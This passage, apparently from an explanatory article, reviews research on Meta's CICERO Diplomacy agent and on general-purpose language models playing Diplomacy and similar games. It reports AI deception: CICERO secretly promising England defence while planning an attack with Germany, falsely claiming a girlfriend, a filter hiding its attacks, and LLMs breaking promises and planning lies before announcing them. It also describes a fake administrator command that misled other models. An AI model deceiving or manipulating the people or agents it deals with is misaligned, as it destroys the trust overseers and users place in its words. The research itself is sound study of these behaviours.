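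Some indirect evidence suggests that talking helped. The researchers compared the orders CICERO submitted in the league with those it would have given before negotiating that turn. They counted support moves between CICERO and another player in which the supported unit made the supported move. Negotiation raised the number from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for human players.

Simulated games are harder to interpret. Against six programs that imitated people, CICERO's average score was 32.0%, and a version that sent no messages averaged 13.7%. But a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%, and CICERO's score rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages. The programs had learned that a player who sends many friendly messages is usually a friend, so they responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. Against six copies of CICERO, the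 extra messages made almost no difference.

### Why the players were not told

webDiplomacy informs its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some types of game include AI agents. It did not tell the league's players which games included CICERO. Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for this. They wanted to find out whether CICERO could pass as human, and they expected that players who knew about it would try to identify it and then favour or avoid it, which would make the comparison with humans unfair.

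The second reason came from the team's earlier no-press games, in which players knew that one of the seven was a bot and some tried to find it so that they could attack it. They often failed because, without conversation, little gave the bot away. Brown told Popular Science that the team did not think CICERO could survive the same scrutiny when players could question it.

After the study, the team told all the participants that they had played with an AI, asked for permission to publish their conversations and offered to put them in touch with the researchers. The players had not been able to choose beforehand whether to negotiate with an AI.

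No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed CICERO was an AI, though one player voiced suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game. The researchers suspect that the short turns helped it go undetected, since people in a hurry make mistakes similar to CICERO's. Secrecy made the comparison fairer, but it also means that the league cannot show how willing people are to cooperate with a player they know is an AI.

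### What CICERO could not take into account

Some of CICERO's mistakes got past the filters. In a test game, it asked Italy to move an army to Venice and then objected to the move. Intents covered only the sender's and recipient's moves, so the planner had little control over when CICERO asked a question, explained itself or revealed something for strategic reasons.

The main limitation Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge is that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn. Its intents included likely moves for the next turn, but these came from imitation, not planning. It did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. The value function's inputs included the board and recent orders but no messages, so it could not distinguish an attack on a stranger from an attack on a player CICERO had just promised peace.

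Before breaking a contract, DeepMind's Learned Deviator estimated whether its victims could retaliate. CICERO had no comparable estimate of how much breaking a promise would hurt its own position. Adam Lerer, another member of the CICERO team, gave this as one reason for abandoning deception, writing that CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying".

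## Did CICERO deceive people, and do newer language models?

Meta published transcripts of CICERO's games, so critics could check the claim that it was honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined them and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar". The journal *Patterns* published a later version of the paper in 2024, and Peter Park told Courthouse News that the team had found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players". The dispute is partly about what counts as deception and partly about what CICERO was planning when it wrote particular messages.

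### The cases in the transcripts

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". They deliberately do not require that the system have beliefs or goals of its own, only that it regularly behave in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

James Hendler, a computer scientist, takes the opposite view in *Would AI Lie to You*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that lying means intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it, and that an AI system cannot lie because it has no intentions. His argument concerns generative AI in general, and it fits CICERO poorly because CICERO had an explicit plan. Whether or not a plan amounts to an intention, one can ask if CICERO's messages matched its plan when it sent them.

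In the main example from *AI Deception*, CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. CICERO finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

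In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to make some easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. The last example came after a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

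Meta's researchers gave their own account in December 2022, before the criticism appeared. MetaAI_Official wrote on Reddit that CICERO might change its mind and not follow through on what it had discussed, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff added that it had only ever "lied" by accident. He said the team could see that CICERO meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. The LessWrong essay *We need to talk about Cicero* calls this the "strategic flexibility" framing.

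### Lies, changes of plan and broken promises

A player who breaks a commitment may have lied when making it, or may have meant it and then changed their plan. The final orders are enough to prove that the player broke the commitment, but proving a lie requires knowing what they were planning at the time. CICERO's plans are hard to tell from its messages alone. It replanned after every message, so an attack could drop out of its plan and return within minutes.

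CICERO broke a commitment when it attacked Russia, but the exchange does not show whether it was already planning the attack when it made the agreement. Its explanation to the Russian player is weak evidence of what it had planned, since the planner had little control over how CICERO explained itself.

The demilitarized zone case looks more like a change of plan, because the agreement with England came before the proposal to Germany. Such a quick reversal by a person might suggest the agreement was never sincere, but CICERO could reverse itself after a single message. Even if the promise was sincere, England could be misled by continuing to rely on it after CICERO dropped it without saying so. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts such an unannounced change as deception, even without intent to deceive, because it affects what the listener believes and does.

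The North Sea promise is the hardest case for Meta to defend. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. The order of the messages does rule out the possibility that CICERO made a sincere promise and Germany later talked it into attacking. But it doesn't quite prove premeditation, because CICERO may not have carried a plan from one conversation to the next as a person would. Its plan might have changed twice. Or the promise might not have reflected any plan, because CICERO's intents covered specific moves, mostly for the current turn, and the promise was an offer to respond if somebody else invaded. A log of CICERO's plans at that moment could settle the matter, but Park and colleagues rely on the messages.

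Their definition applies either way, as long as the false beliefs were part of a pattern. CICERO's design is arguably better evidence of a pattern than the transcripts are. Meta's team added a filter to stop CICERO's messages from giving away its attacks. Hiding attacks this way need not involve lying, but it makes "honest" too favorable a description.

CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend was an outright falsehood that no change of plan can explain. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. But CICERO's planner dealt only with moves on the board, so the language model was probably just writing what a person might write. The players already falsely believed that they were talking to a person, and Meta had chosen not to correct them.

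### Games with players who knew about CICERO

A few striking examples can't show how often CICERO misled people. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May calls the amount of deception "an important and difficult question". *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, which May co-wrote, tried to measure it in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, who knew they were facing an AI, and copies of CICERO filled the other places.

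Before each negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves. They labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked any message they received that they thought was a lie. A program then translated the messages into moves and compared these with the final orders.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, though its copies held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also averaged more supply centres than the humans with each of the seven powers. The human players became fairly good at identifying CICERO, so its success did not depend on passing as human. However, each game included several copies, so the humans could not all gang up on a single bot, which Meta's team had feared would happen in the league.

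| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments, share of messages | Suspected lies, share of messages | Persuasion, share of attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% | not measured | 8.6% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 0.57% | not measured | 7.0% |

Human players suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although the detection program found broken commitments in half as large a share of CICERO's messages as of theirs. Their suspicions were a poor guide to lies. In the messages between humans, recipients suspected 162 lies and senders admitted to 45, but only five messages were both suspected and admitted. Players may also have distrusted CICERO simply because they took it for a machine.

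People marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, about 5.3%, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to each other. The researchers think people lied to CICERO more because they expected it not to hold a grudge.

The figures for broken commitments are also unreliable. When the team checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, the program had a precision of 0.51, so only about half of the broken commitments it reported were real. Its recall was 0.71, so it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. If these error rates were the same for CICERO and humans, about 27 of the 53 cases in CICERO's messages to humans were real, and so were about 18 of the 35 in messages between humans. But the rates may well differ, because CICERO tended to write about specific moves, which are easier for a program to interpret than looser human conversation.

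Counting broken commitments per message also favours CICERO, because it wrote about twice as many messages per player as the humans did. Per game, each copy of CICERO averaged 1.3 reported broken commitments and each human averaged 1.4. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think CICERO broke its word more often than people did, but it is only weak evidence that CICERO was more reliable.

It also doesn't refute Park and colleagues, because the program could recognize only promises about particular moves. It didn't detect that a human playing Italy had deceived CICERO by agreeing to an alliance CICERO had proposed, and it could easily have missed a promise like the one about the North Sea.

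The results for persuasion are firmer, with a precision of 0.81. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient ordered a move that the sender had suggested and the recipient had not planned before the conversation. Humans and CICERO both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but CICERO's suggestions to humans worked half as often as those between humans. CICERO's conversation was more transactional than that of good players, who build alliances over time.

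If CICERO was not especially persuasive, its victories probably came mostly from its choice of moves. The researchers tested this in 180 games between seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages. In a third of the games, the messages were ordinary English. In another third, only messages about game actions got through, and in the rest, the program sent random messages from old human games. Messages about game actions gave the best results, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The 95% interval for the messages' effect ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so they may have had no benefit over random ones.

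Copies of CICERO plan in the same way, so they can predict each other unusually well and may need to talk less than people do. Still, the result casts doubt on the claim in *AI Deception* that repeated deception helped CICERO win the North Sea game. CICERO may have misled England but still won mainly because it was better at moving its units.

### General-purpose models at the same table

Meta trained CICERO specifically for Diplomacy, but by 2025 general-purpose language models could play the whole game from a written description of the board. Alex Duffy set up public games between them and described the results in Every's *AI Diplomacy*. He reported that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory.

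Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, turned the idea into a more controlled test. Their software gives a model the positions of all units, its possible moves, its relationships with the other players and a private diary. The model exchanges messages with the other players and then submits orders. To make the results comparable, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended no later than the game year 1925. The score combined how long the model survived, how many centres it held and how early it won.

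o3 scored highest, with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6. The smallest model in the published ranking, Gemma-3-12B, scored 29.4. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, so even games that ran to the end included many basic mistakes.

The other players were much friendlier towards o3 than towards Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether these good relations were holding o3 back by making it reluctant to attack its allies, so they repeated the games without negotiation. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. Only the larger lead was statistically significant, but the reported p-values (0.79 and 0.021) imply so much uncertainty that negotiation may have made no difference to the gap. If negotiation did narrow the gap, it may have helped Kimi-K2 rather than made o3 reluctant to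 attack.

The researchers also tracked promises by four models in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another judged whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. These rates can't be compared with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including the many that contained no promise.

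All four models broke promises of support or joint attack most often, about 60% to 78% of the time. They broke promises to stay neutral only 10% to 30% of the time. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models understand which promises would restrict them most. Another possible explanation is that promises of support are harder to keep. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a precise and legal order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The judges counted failures to act as broken promises, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. The judging was also only moderately consistent, even between copies of GPT-4o.

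A separate experiment tested how easily models could be misled. Various models played Turkey and used assigned tactics to try to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these tactics and shifted the other players' attitudes more than twice as far. Because the researchers told Turkey to lie, the experiment shows how easily Mistral-Small was misled, but not how often models lie without being told to.

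Instructions made a large difference to play. With prompts that urged it to attack, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France instead of three. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* similarly describes GPT-5 as highly steerable in Diplomacy. How honestly a model plays may therefore depend a good deal on what its prompt says about winning.

Other research looks at how models negotiate, whether or not they keep their word. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, including discussing moves, sharing information, building rapport, apologizing and reassuring, in about 4,000 human games. Players who used more of any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport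 (0.20). These correlations are modest, and the cause could run the other way, since a player who is doing well may have more to discuss and more people who want to talk.

The team then asked three small models to write the next message in 1,000 real negotiations. All three fell short of human players in expressing personal thoughts and reassuring their partners. Training the models on 18,420 messages from turns in which the human sender gained centres brought their style closer to that of human players. Li and colleagues did not test whether this helped the models win. Their labels also don't distinguish sincere reassurance from the kind that precedes an attack, so a model could become more human-like on this measure without becoming more trustworthy.

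The models in these studies are now old. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had newer models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team must avoid exposure. The models carried out elaborate joint bluffs but still had trouble with long-term strategy. Unlike Diplomacy, where players can choose whether to deceive, this game requires the evil team to do so, so it tests whether models can lie well.

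Simpler games show more clearly what models do with that choice. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six kinds of one-round game, in which each model announced a move and then chose one. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of cases, and most usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise.

That leaves open whether the models meant the announcement when they made it, a question that is also unanswered for CICERO and the North Sea. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had each model write a private plan before its public announcement, so they could compare the plan, the announcement and the final move. In the games with the most deception, for more than 90% of the broken announcements, the model had already planned a different move before making the announcement.
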